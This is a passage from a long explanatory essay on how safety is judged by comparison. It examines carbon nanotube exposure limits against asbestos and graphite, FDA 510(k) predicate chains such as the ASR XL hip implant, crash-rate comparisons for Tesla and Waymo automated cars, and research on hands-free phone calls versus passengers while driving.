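In 2008, Craig Poland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested whether long nanotubes behave like long asbestos fibres. They injected small doses into the abdomens of mice, because the abdomen has a lining similar to the pleura. Each mouse received one of four nanotube samples (two long and two short), long asbestos or short asbestos. Yong reports that in mice given long fibres of either material, fluid washed from the abdominal cavity contained immune cells and proteins that indicate strong inflammation. These mice also had granulomas, clumps of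 immune cells that form around material they cannot digest. Short asbestos and short, tangled nanotubes caused no significant inflammation. Donaldson and colleagues later wrote that the long nanotubes caused at least as much inflammation and scarring as long asbestos.

Because the team injected the nanotubes, the experiment could not show whether inhaled ones would reach the lining. It also could not show whether the inflammation would lead to cancer. Later animal studies supplied some of this evidence. *Occupational Exposure to Carbon Nanotubes and Nanofibers* (2013), from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, cites studies in which multi-walled nanotubes moved from the air sacs of mice into the space around the lungs. It also cites a study in which nanotubes injected into rats caused mesothelioma, depending on their thickness and rigidity.

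Experiments with silver wires support the idea that shape matters more than chemistry. Researchers used wires of precisely known length to estimate that fibres start to get stuck in the lining at about 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), according to *Carbon Nanotubes and Other Engineered Nanoparticles Induced Pathophysiology on Mesothelial Cells*. Macrophages cannot fully engulf fibres longer than about 10 micrometres.

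### A limit 5,000 times lower

NIOSH, which recommends exposure limits but does not set legal ones, reviewed 54 animal studies. Lung inflammation appeared in 44 of them and scarring in 25. NIOSH recommended limiting workers' exposure to 1 microgram of nanotubes per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift. The legal limit for graphite dust fine enough to reach the deep lung was 5,000 micrograms. A worker would inhale as much dust in one shift at the graphite limit as in 5,000 shifts, or about 20 years of work, at the NIOSH limit. NIOSH concluded that the graphite limit "would not protect workers".

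NIOSH chose 1 microgram partly because that was the smallest amount its method could reliably measure, so the ratio of 5,000 does not mean that nanotubes are 5,000 times as toxic as graphite. NIOSH estimated that some risk remained even at that level. The evidence came from animals, and in 2013 NIOSH knew of no worker whom nanotubes had harmed. Still, other groups had proposed limits of between 1 and 50 micrograms, and even the most lenient of these is 100 times stricter than the limit borrowed from graphite, which implies that the borrowed limit was far too high.

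Some suppliers went on using the exposure limits for graphite. A data sheet from the seller Cheap Tubes, apparently from 2016, lists 5 milligrams per cubic metre for the finest dust, with a note that the exposure limits are "based on synthetic graphite".

### Comparing nanotubes to asbestos

People who reject the comparison with graphite often compare nanotubes to asbestos instead. CAREX Canada's *Carbon Nanotubes Profile* mentions the nickname "new asbestos" but cautions that nanotubes are less widely used than asbestos was and that their health risks are less well understood. The comparison fits long, stiff nanotubes fairly well but fits short or tangled ones badly, because macrophages can engulf those. Short or tangled nanotubes may still inflame or scar the lung itself, as other dusts do, and NIOSH applied its limit to all nanotubes because nobody could yet say which kinds were safe.

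The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has drawn a similar distinction. *Some Nanomaterials and Some Fibres* (IARC, 2017) classed one multi-walled product, MWCNT-7, as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" because it causes cancer in animals, but found the evidence on all other nanotubes too weak to classify them either way. IARC (2026) has announced meetings up to October 2027, and none will revisit nanotubes.

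The European Union has gone further. Since May 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2564* (2024) has classified certain multi-walled tubes as category 1B carcinogens, which means that regulators presume, largely from animal evidence, that the tubes can cause cancer in people. The rule covers tubes at least 5 micrometres long and between 30 nanometres and 3 micrometres wide, so the legal category now depends on shape, although the official name still describes them as "synthetic graphite in tubular shape". Some companies and other interested parties contested the science, but the Commission found that their evidence did not cast doubt on it.

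Results for other carbon fibres are also evidence against a blanket comparison. In *Difference in carcinogenicities of two different vapor grown carbon fibers*, researchers put either MWCNT-7 or another carbon fibre into the windpipes of rats. The other material had fewer fibres longer than 10 micrometres, and fewer of its fibres were found in the chest cavity. The researchers thought length was one reason the two materials had different effects. *A Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Thick Rigid and Thin Flexible* (Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues, 2025) still describes the cancer risk of multi-walled nanotubes as "not well defined". Neither graphite nor asbestos is therefore a reliable guide to how harmful a dose of tubes of an untested shape would be.

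### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

A gap in the rules allowed nanotubes to be judged by comparison, but for many medical devices in the United States, the rules themselves provide for it. A company can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear a new device because it is "substantially equivalent" to a device the agency has already allowed, called the predicate. This is the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The predicate may have reached the market by resembling an older device, and so on back to devices on sale before 1976, when Congress set up the system.

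Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, point out that clearance means only that the FDA considers a device at least as safe and effective as its predicate. Many predicates have never been assessed for safety or effectiveness. A device recalled by its maker can still serve as a predicate unless the FDA has formally removed it from the market or a court has ruled against it.

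Congress intended high-risk devices to go through premarket approval, a stricter process that requires clinical data. It temporarily let them use the 510(k) route instead, and in 1990 it told the FDA to schedule an end to the exception. In December 2012, 19 types of high-risk device could still use the 510(k) route, including metal-on-metal hips, in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup.

One of these hips was DePuy's ASR XL, which the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's national joint registry, which tracks how long artificial joints last, reported that surgeons had to redo an unusually high share of ASR XL operations. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL operations had to be redone within five years, more than four times the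 average for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide that year. In May 2011, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012), the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to conduct follow-up studies.

Ardaugh and colleagues used FDA records to trace the ASR XL's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. The devices included 52 versions of the hip socket and 15 heads and sleeves. The ancestry went back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), from a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the researchers' finding that all three had gone out of use long before 2008 because they needed repeat surgery much more often than other hips.

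A new hip implant could therefore be "no worse than" its predecessors and still be bad. Europe's railway rule guards against this by requiring that the reference system would still qualify for approval today. The 510(k) route had no such condition, so a company could satisfy the severity premise by choosing a predicate that had itself performed badly.

The ASR XL also combined features from different predicates. The FDA accepted its surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size because each resembled a feature of an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". Similarly, one older ladder may be as tall as a new one and another may have equally narrow feet, but neither shows that a tall ladder with narrow feet will stay upright.

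### How small differences add up

A chain of devices can start with a good one and end with a much worse one, even if each new model closely resembles the last. Suppose surgeons have to redo 3% of operations with the first hip within five years, and each new model fails slightly more often than the one before it. Over many models, these small increases can add up to a much higher failure rate.

| Each model's failure rate is higher than the last by | After 5 models | After 10 | After 15 | After 20 |
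|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 20.2% |

If each step raises the failure rate by 10%, the rate quadruples in 15 steps. The 510(k) route requires each device to be no less safe than its predicate, but a decline can go through if nobody can detect it. The first step in the bottom row raises the failure rate from 3% to 3.3%. Researchers would need to follow about 53,000 patients with each hip for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. They would need only about 120 patients with each to tell the fifteenth model from the original. The accumulated difference is easy to find, but only if someone compares the new device with the original, or with the best hip on the market, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

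The table assumes that every model is worse than the last. If each model were equally likely to be 10% worse or about 10% better, most of the changes would cancel, and after 15 steps the failure rate would typically be within a factor of about 1.5 of where it began. Engineers also try to improve devices, and often succeed. A large decline in reliability therefore requires some steady pressure, such as designers choosing features that surgeons like or that cost less, when they can't see the effect on long-term failure.

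The ASR XL is weak evidence for this kind of drift. Its 95 ancestors form a branching family tree, so each line of descent had far fewer than 95 steps, and the earliest hips in the tree were already poor. That bad starting point and the new combination of features could explain its failure without any gradual decline.

### Recalls that run in families

Two studies published in *JAMA* in January 2023 examined whether safety problems pass down these chains more generally. The first, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), looked at 156 devices that were cleared through the 510(k) route and had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for products likely to cause serious harm or death. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that the researchers could trace predicates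 for 127 of the devices, and that 44% of these had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall.

That percentage needs a comparison, because recalled predicates might be just as common among devices that never had a recall. The researchers therefore also estimated relative risk, and found that a device was 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall if it descended from a recalled one. Of the 104 recalled devices that had served as predicates for later products, 50 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

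The second study examined more than 35,000 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. According to the University of Minnesota, devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81% more likely to face a recall than devices whose predicates had none. Devices that cited several predicates also had more recalls, which fits the worry about split predicates, although complicated devices may need more predicates. Devices with older predicates had fewer recalls. An older predicate may be a safer reference because its faults have had more time to show, provided that it is still a good device.

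It is unclear how much of this a stricter review could have prevented. Only about a quarter of the recalled predicates in the first study were recalled before the FDA cleared the next device, so in most cases the reviewers could not have known about the recall. An expert quoted by RAPS (2023) objects that a recall can follow from unforeseen circumstances, or from a change to a product that was safe when the FDA cleared it. A manufacturing fault, for instance, has no bearing on whether the original comparison was sound. But devices that share a design can also share a fault, so a later recall of the predicate is a good reason to re-examine the devices descended from it. The University of Minnesota notes that companies did not have to tell the FDA when a predicate was under recall.

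### The case for the 510(k) route

Most devices that come through this route never have a serious recall. According to figures reported by MedTech Dive, the FDA cleared 35,176 devices from 2003 to 2018, or about 2,200 a year. There were 156 Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021, or about 31 a year, which is roughly one for every 70 clearances. This is only a rough guide because the periods differ. If 1% of devices without a recalled ancestor have a Class I recall, a 6.4-fold increase would put the rate at only about 6% for devices with a recalled ancestor.

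Recalls also miss some failures. A hip implant that wears out after six years instead of fifteen may never trigger a recall if nobody is counting early failures. Registries in Australia and Britain tracked them for the ASR XL.

Requiring clinical trials can also do harm. Suppose a new heart valve would prevent 200 deaths a year. If a regulator holds it back for a two-year trial, 400 people will die whom it would have saved. For a new handle on a surgical clamp, a trial would take money and patients away from research that needs them more. Premarket approval isn't a complete remedy either. Rita Redberg, one of the three researchers who traced the ASR XL's ancestry, told UCSF (2013) that even this stricter process does not always involve randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the new device.

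These are good reasons to approve small changes to well-understood devices by comparison. They are much weaker for an implant that combines features in a new way, is hard to remove, and whose earliest predecessors failed. A trial with little more than a hundred patients in each group, comparing the ASR XL with an ordinary hip that had a 3% failure rate, could have detected a gap as large as the one in the British figures. It might have taken up to five years. Some evidence was available sooner. According to Ardaugh and colleagues, the Australian registry's comparison with conventional hips showed the high failure rate after nine months.

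## Automated cars and human drivers: choosing a fair crash rate

A hip registry can compare implants because it counts the same event, a repeat operation, for every patient. But police, insurers and carmakers count different crash events on different roads, so a claim that automated cars crash less often than human drivers depends heavily on which crashes and miles are counted. The claim is an instance of the frequency premise, which requires comparable exposure.

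### What has to match

Suppose an automated system and human drivers are equally safe on every road. Both have 0.25 crashes per million miles on motorways and 1 per million in cities. The system drives 90% of its miles on motorways, and people drive 30% of theirs there.

System: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325 crashes per million miles

People: 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.775 crashes per million miles

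The system looks 2.4 times safer, though using it would not prevent any crashes. The apparent advantage disappears if we compare the system with human drivers on each type of road separately, or calculate its crash rate for the same mix of roads that people drive.

Anything else that affects crash risk can distort the result in the same way. City centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. Some driving aids don't work in snow, so their records come mostly from good weather. Young drivers crash more than middle-aged ones, and new cars have safety features that twelve-year-old cars lack. The 2016 drone estimate had a similar fault, since it compared a rate per hour of bird flight with a benchmark per hour of aircraft flight.

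A fair comparison needs similar kinds of crashes as well as similar miles. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimates that people do not report about 60% of property-damage crashes and about 32% of injury crashes to the police. But until June 2025, companies running automated cars had to report almost any physical contact. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed 736 of these crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, and judged 78% too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. Comparing the raw count with police statistics therefore makes automated cars look more than four times as crash-prone as a like-for-like count would.

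Crash rates can also differ in whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo, a robotaxi company, points out that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the figure of 1.9 would make a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver look about 1.7 times as dangerous.

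### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, compared with a US average of one per 702,000 miles. Hareyan, in Torque News, describes the resulting claim that Autopilot is nine times safer than human drivers.

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) tested an earlier and fairer version of Tesla's comparison, between Teslas on Autopilot and Teslas driven by hand with features such as automatic emergency braking. From mid-2018 to early 2021, the cars on Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile. But a study of drivers around Boston found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles an hour or more, compared with 30% of miles driven by hand. A larger US study found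 about twice as many crashes per mile off the motorway as on it. At that ratio, the difference in roads alone would give the cars driven by hand 1.6 times as many crashes per mile as those on Autopilot. After Goodall adjusted for the mix of roads, Autopilot's 43% advantage shrank to 10%.

The 10% figure is rough because Goodall had to treat every road with a limit of at least 55 miles an hour as a motorway and use data from other makes of car for the ratio of crash rates between other roads and motorways. The same calculation would make Autopilot about 6% worse than driving by hand if other roads were 2.5 times as dangerous as motorways, and 26% better if they were 1.5 times as dangerous. Goodall also estimated that Tesla's crash rates would be about 11% higher if its owners had the same spread of ages as US drivers in general. This age difference matters when comparing Teslas with the public's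 cars, but much less when comparing Teslas with each other.

Tesla later changed the comparison group. In January 2023, it merged its two categories of manually driven cars, those with active safety features and those without, and revised its past figures. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) examines the effect. In the 11 quarters that Goodall had re-weighted, Autopilot's average rate barely changed. The rate for manual driving rose from 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles with safety features to 71.3 in the merged category, which widened Autopilot's unadjusted advantage from 43% to 62%. In eight of the 11 quarters, the merged rate was higher than both of the old rates. It would be expected to be close to the old rate with safety features, since emergency braking switches itself on at the start of every drive. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and crashes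 in which no airbag or other restraint deployed. Goodall suggests some data may be missing, but says more information is needed to draw conclusions.

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also handles city streets, again with a driver watching. According to Electrek, Tesla advertises one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the system on, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting an application for European approval, is detailed enough to show how much this advantage depends on the comparison group. From January to October 2025, North American cars using the system drove 5.0 million miles per major collision, which Tesla defines as one that sets off an airbag or similar restraint.

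| Compared with | Miles per major collision | How many times safer the system looks |
|---|---|---|
| The average US vehicle | 660,000 | 7.6 |
| Older Teslas without active safety features, driven by hand | 850,000 | 5.9 |
| Teslas with active safety features, driven by hand | 1.97 million | 2.5 |
| The same cars, after re-weighting the system's miles to their mix of roads | 1.97 million | 1.9 |

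Most of the advertised advantage therefore comes from comparing new cars with old ones and motorways with other roads. The national figure also counts a different kind of crash. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators object that Tesla counts its own airbag crashes but takes the national figure from crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are milder. Tesla replies that the towing data was the closest match in severity among the federal sources it considered, and that its assumptions could push the average either way. It adds, correctly, that the comparison within its own fleet is the most direct, which is a reason to quote a figure near 2 instead of 8.

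It is harder to judge whether the remaining factor of 1.9 is real. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvre. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that drivers use the system on easier miles, and that Tesla may never receive data from the worst crashes because they destroy the car's transmitter. Tesla also attributes a crash to the system only if it was on in the five seconds before the crash, whereas the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Koopman concluded that Tesla's November 2025 report was of no use for judging safety. The later breakdown by type of road is more useful, since the system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manual driving, depending on the road. For the whole difference to be an illusion, drivers would have to use the system in conditions about half as dangerous as usual for the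 same type of road. That would be a large effect, but it is possible because drivers can take over before a difficult junction. Even if the advantage is real, it belongs to the system and its supervising driver together, so it does not show how the car would perform alone.

Mismatched definitions can also exaggerate the danger. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for its ordinary drivers. Even with only 14 crashes, a fourfold gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least about 5 miles an hour. Federal crash reports have no such threshold, and Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed the vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mile an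 hour. If the 14 crashes include bumps like these, the gap between robotaxis and ordinary drivers could be much smaller, or absent.

### Waymo's comparisons

Waymo's taxis have no human driver, so its record does not depend on when a driver switches the system on. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without one in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published crash reductions, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human figure.

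| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. They take police-reported crashes and traffic volumes from the counties where Waymo operates, leave out motorways, and give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. They count crashed vehicles on both sides of the comparison, regardless of fault. They also adjust the number of human drivers' injury crashes for the 32% that people do not report.

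The weighting by area has a large effect. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who used police reports from the wider urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes, found a human rate of 1.27. That adjustment explains a factor of about 1.5 of the gap, and much of the rest probably reflects the difference between dense central streets and the suburbs. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark and 47% below the lower figure, so it is lower in both comparisons, but the size of the reduction depends on the choice of area.

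Teoh and colleagues also checked the comparison using a different method. They counted only crashes that they thought a reasonable person would have reported, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had on comparable roads (95% interval 60% to 75%). In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but on very few miles. The mileage still came from Waymo, because no federal rule requires companies to report it.

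One objection critics raise to these comparisons is that about half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, although empty cars still help to explain why injuries are rarer.

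Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance claims offer a partial test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, carried out by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars, so vehicle age explains little of the gap. Nobody has a good count of the miles that sober, attentive people drive, so a comparison with them is not yet possible. The average driver is the right comparison if a robotaxi replaces a typical trip, but a sober passenger deciding whether to drive home needs a stricter one.

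The roads are also not perfectly matched. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes, but only 8% of human drivers' crashes, were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less. Waymo's weighting by area should correct for some of this difference, but it cannot correct for conditions the cars have rarely driven in, such as snow, since none of Waymo's current cities gets much. The cars also drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

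Waymo's crash record also can't be applied to another company's cars. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared Waymo and its then rival Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers and Cruise had considerably more, so driverless cars as a whole would have been a poor reference class for either company.

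### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet provides little evidence about their rate. If deaths occur at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

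NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives a US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. An automated fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. If it had one death, it would need about 430 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. To match that rate, a fleet with no deaths would need about 303 million miles.

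This argument about automated cars goes back to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that developers would have to drive their cars hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to show that it matched the national death rate. They concluded that test drives alone could not prove a car safe before its release. Waymo's cars have now driven almost the shortest of these distances, but mostly after entering service, so the public shared the risk while Waymo gathered the evidence.

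The national death rate is a poor match for city taxis because it includes motorways and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, the rate for human drivers in Waymo's areas, excluding motorways, is about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo would need 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the upper bound on its own rate down to that level. The 50 million miles in the study included no fatal crash, which puts the upper bound at 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

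Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's full 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish its fatal crashes separately, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its low rate of serious injuries is encouraging, since whatever prevents those crashes should prevent many deaths too, but it is indirect evidence. The bound also assumes that all the miles are alike, but Waymo pools miles from successive versions of its software. A clean record for old versions is weaker evidence about a new one that behaves differently.

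### What an average hides

A low overall rate can conceal types of crash that have fallen much less, or not at all. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human total. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a crash type's share depends on how its rate changes relative to the total. Waymo's cars have fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but these crashes take up a larger share because other types fell further.

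Automated cars can also fail in ways that people seldom do. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the pedestrian along the road. This counts as one event in a crash rate, the same as a collision at a junction. Crash rates also leave out harms that don't involve a crash. The senators' letter cites a report that five Waymo cars blocked emergency responders during a shooting. Regulators therefore consider specific faults as well as averages. Koopman notes that a vehicle with an acceptable crash rate can still face a recall for dangerous behaviour, as Tesla's system already has.

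The largest difference from human drivers is that a whole fleet can share a fault. When one person misreads a new type of traffic signal, the driver behind may still read it correctly, but if a software update causes the mistake, every car with that update may make it. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reports that in October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla's system was disobeying traffic signals and stop signs. The investigation covered about 2.9 million vehicles equipped for the system, though not all their owners use it.

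Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a day and has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, or seven a day. Human drivers covering the same distance have 38. One morning, a faulty update causes 500 extra injury crashes before the company can stop the cars. The fleet's rate for the year rises from 0.70 to 0.84, still less than a quarter of the human rate. But hospitals have to treat the victims of 500 crashes at once, and they could not have predicted this from the previous year's driving record. Comparisons of rare disasters, such as reactor accidents, have the same problem.

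Because the cars share software, engineers who find a fix for the fault can also apply it to every car, whereas millions of human drivers would each have to learn to read the new signal. A company can limit the damage from a bad update by sending updates to a small part of the fleet first. This works for faults that show up quickly on ordinary roads, but a fault that appears only in heavy snow could pass the trial and reach every car before winter.

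## Phone calls at the wheel and the Boeing 737 MAX: safeguards that did not carry over

Tesla's crash figures for Autopilot depend partly on drivers who watch the road and take over when something looks wrong. Many familiar hazards are likewise mild because somebody notices the danger and reacts. Talking to a passenger while driving does little harm if both people stop talking at a busy junction, and a familiar aircraft fault rarely kills anyone if the crew recognises it. In such cases, the safeguards premise holds only if people can react to the new hazard in the same way.

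### What a passenger can see

Many countries ban drivers from holding a phone but allow hands-free calls. People often defend these calls as no worse than talking to a passenger. Both leave the driver's hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and hardly anyone wants to ban conversation in cars.

Drews, Pasupathi and Strayer (2008), in *Passenger and Cell Phone Conversations in Simulated Driving*, tested this with pairs of friends. One friend drove along a simulated motorway while the other sat alongside or talked over a hands-free phone. The researchers asked the pairs to discuss times when their lives had been in danger, and told the driver to leave the road at a rest area. They measured the driver's speed, distance from the car ahead and ability to stay in lane, recorded whether the driver took the exit, and analysed what the friends said.

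Drivers on the phone made the most errors. They wandered more within their lane, and about half of them missed the rest area, compared with about one in eight of those talking to a passenger. The conversations suggest that passengers helped by adjusting what they said to the traffic, which a caller at home can't see. Passengers and drivers talked about the traffic more often than people on the phone did. When the traffic became more demanding, drivers with passengers spoke less, and both friends used simpler language.

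*Driving while conversing* describes a more direct test of this explanation, using a phone modified to give warning tones. Conversations on this phone followed patterns similar to those with passengers, and the drivers performed nearly as well as drivers who weren't talking. The paper therefore attributes the passenger's advantage to adjusting the conversation rather than to being in the car.

*Simulated Driving Performance is Worse with a Passenger* (Rivardo, Pacella and Klein, 2008) found the opposite in a simulator. Rivardo and colleagues expected a passenger's view of the road to help, but people drove worst with a normal passenger, and about as well with a "blind" passenger, who stood in for a caller, as they did alone. The researchers suggest that the easy topic (holidays) and the participants' casual attitude may have affected the result. If so, the safeguard depends on passengers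 paying attention to the road, which they don't always do.

### Phone records and crashes

In *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions*, Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997) studied real crashes rather than simulated driving, in which drivers cannot get hurt and talk when a researcher tells them to. They obtained the phone bills of 699 Toronto drivers who had been in collisions that damaged property but injured nobody. For each driver, they compared phone use in the ten minutes before the collision with phone use in the same ten minutes on the previous day. Because this "case-crossover" method compares drivers with themselves, a driver's age or general recklessness cannot explain a difference between the two periods.

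Of the 699 drivers, 157 had used the phone only in the ten minutes before the collision, and 24 only in the earlier period. Another 13 had used it in both, so their calls don't help distinguish the two periods. The ratio of 157 to 24 gives a relative risk of 6.5. But some of the drivers would not have been on the road during the earlier period, and so could not have made a call at the wheel. In a separate preliminary survey of 100 people, 35% had not been driving then. Multiplying 6.5 by 0.65 lowers the estimate to about 4.3.

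McEvoy, Stevenson and colleagues, in *Role of mobile phones in motor vehicle crashes resulting in hospital attendance* (2005), applied the method to 456 drivers who went to hospital after crashes in Perth, Australia. They used only comparison periods in which the drivers said they had been driving. Drivers had used a phone in 9% of the periods just before a crash and 3% of the comparison periods. Both studies found roughly a fourfold increase in risk, and neither found evidence that hands-free phones were safer.

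| Relative risk of a crash (95% interval) | All phones | Hands-free | Hand-held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Tibshirani | 4.3 (3.0–6.5) | 5.9 (2.9–24.0) | 3.9 (2.7–6.1) |
| McEvoy and colleagues | 4.1 (2.2–7.7) | 3.8 (1.8–8.0) | 4.9 (1.6–15.5) |

The intervals for hands-free phones are wide because only 41 drivers in Toronto and 27 in Perth had used one just before crashing. McEvoy and colleagues also counted a call as hands-free if the car contained a hands-free device, whether or not the driver used it. Most drivers with these devices said they nearly always used them.

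These figures compare driving during a call with driving without one, so checking the claim about passengers also requires an estimate of the risk from carrying them. *The contribution of passengers versus mobile phone use to motor vehicle crashes* (McEvoy, Stevenson and Woodward, 2007) provides one from the same city. It compared 274 drivers in hospital after a crash with 1,096 drivers at service stations, matched to the place, time and day of the crashes. Carrying a passenger raised the odds of a crash by about 60%, and carrying two or more roughly doubled them. Both increases are well below the fourfold increase for phones.

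The passenger figure, though, covers every driver with someone else in the car, including those sitting in silence. If only talking raises the risk and passengers talk half the time, a 60% increase overall means the risk is about 2.2 times as high while they talk. If they talk a fifth of the time, it is four times as high, the same as the phone figure. The phone figure also includes time when drivers weren't talking, since calls in Toronto lasted 2.3 minutes on average and many would have ended before the crash. The Perth studies therefore support the view that calls are riskier than passengers, but they don't measure how much riskier a minute of talking on the phone is than a minute of talking to a passenger.

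Passengers are a serious hazard for teenage drivers. Chen, Baker and colleagues (2000), in *Carrying Passengers as a Risk Factor for Crashes Fatal to 16- and 17-Year-Old Drivers*, found that a 16-year-old's risk of death per trip was 39% higher with one passenger than when driving alone, and 2.8 times as high with three or more. A hands-free call might well be no more dangerous for a 16-year-old than a car full of friends, but that is a poor reason to allow it.

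### Cameras in cars

Researchers who film people driving their own vehicles have found much smaller effects from talking on the phone. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute has done much of this "naturalistic" work. *The link between texting and motor vehicle collision frequency* reports the institute's best-known result, that texting made a crash or near-crash 23 times as likely. Drivers who texted looked away from the road for an average of 4.6 seconds out of 6.

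The institute found nothing similar for conversation. *Driver Distraction in Commercial Vehicle Operations* (Olson, Hanowski and colleagues, 2009) found that truck drivers had fewer crashes, near-crashes and other dangerous incidents while talking hands-free than at other times. Fitch, Soccolich and colleagues (2013) filmed about 200 ordinary drivers for *The Impact of Hand-Held and Hands-Free Cell Phone Use on Driving Performance and Safety-Critical Event Risk*. They found no increase in risk from talking on any kind of phone, though tasks that took the driver's eyes off the road were dangerous.

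Part of the disagreement is about what counts as using a phone. A billing record shows that a call took place within ten minutes of a crash, but the driver may have crashed while dialling or feeling for an earpiece. Video lets researchers separate handling the phone from talking on it. If handling the phone causes most of the harm, studies based on phone bills will find a large risk even when video studies find little risk from talking.

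Drivers also choose when to call. Many wait for an easy stretch of road, and a bored truck driver may stay more alert by talking. This choice is a safeguard on real roads, but it is missing in a simulator where a researcher starts the conversation. It can also make talking look safer than it is, because a camera study may be comparing calls on empty roads with silence in heavy traffic. Phone-bill studies can make calls look more dangerous than they are, since an upsetting day may lead to both more calls and worse driving.

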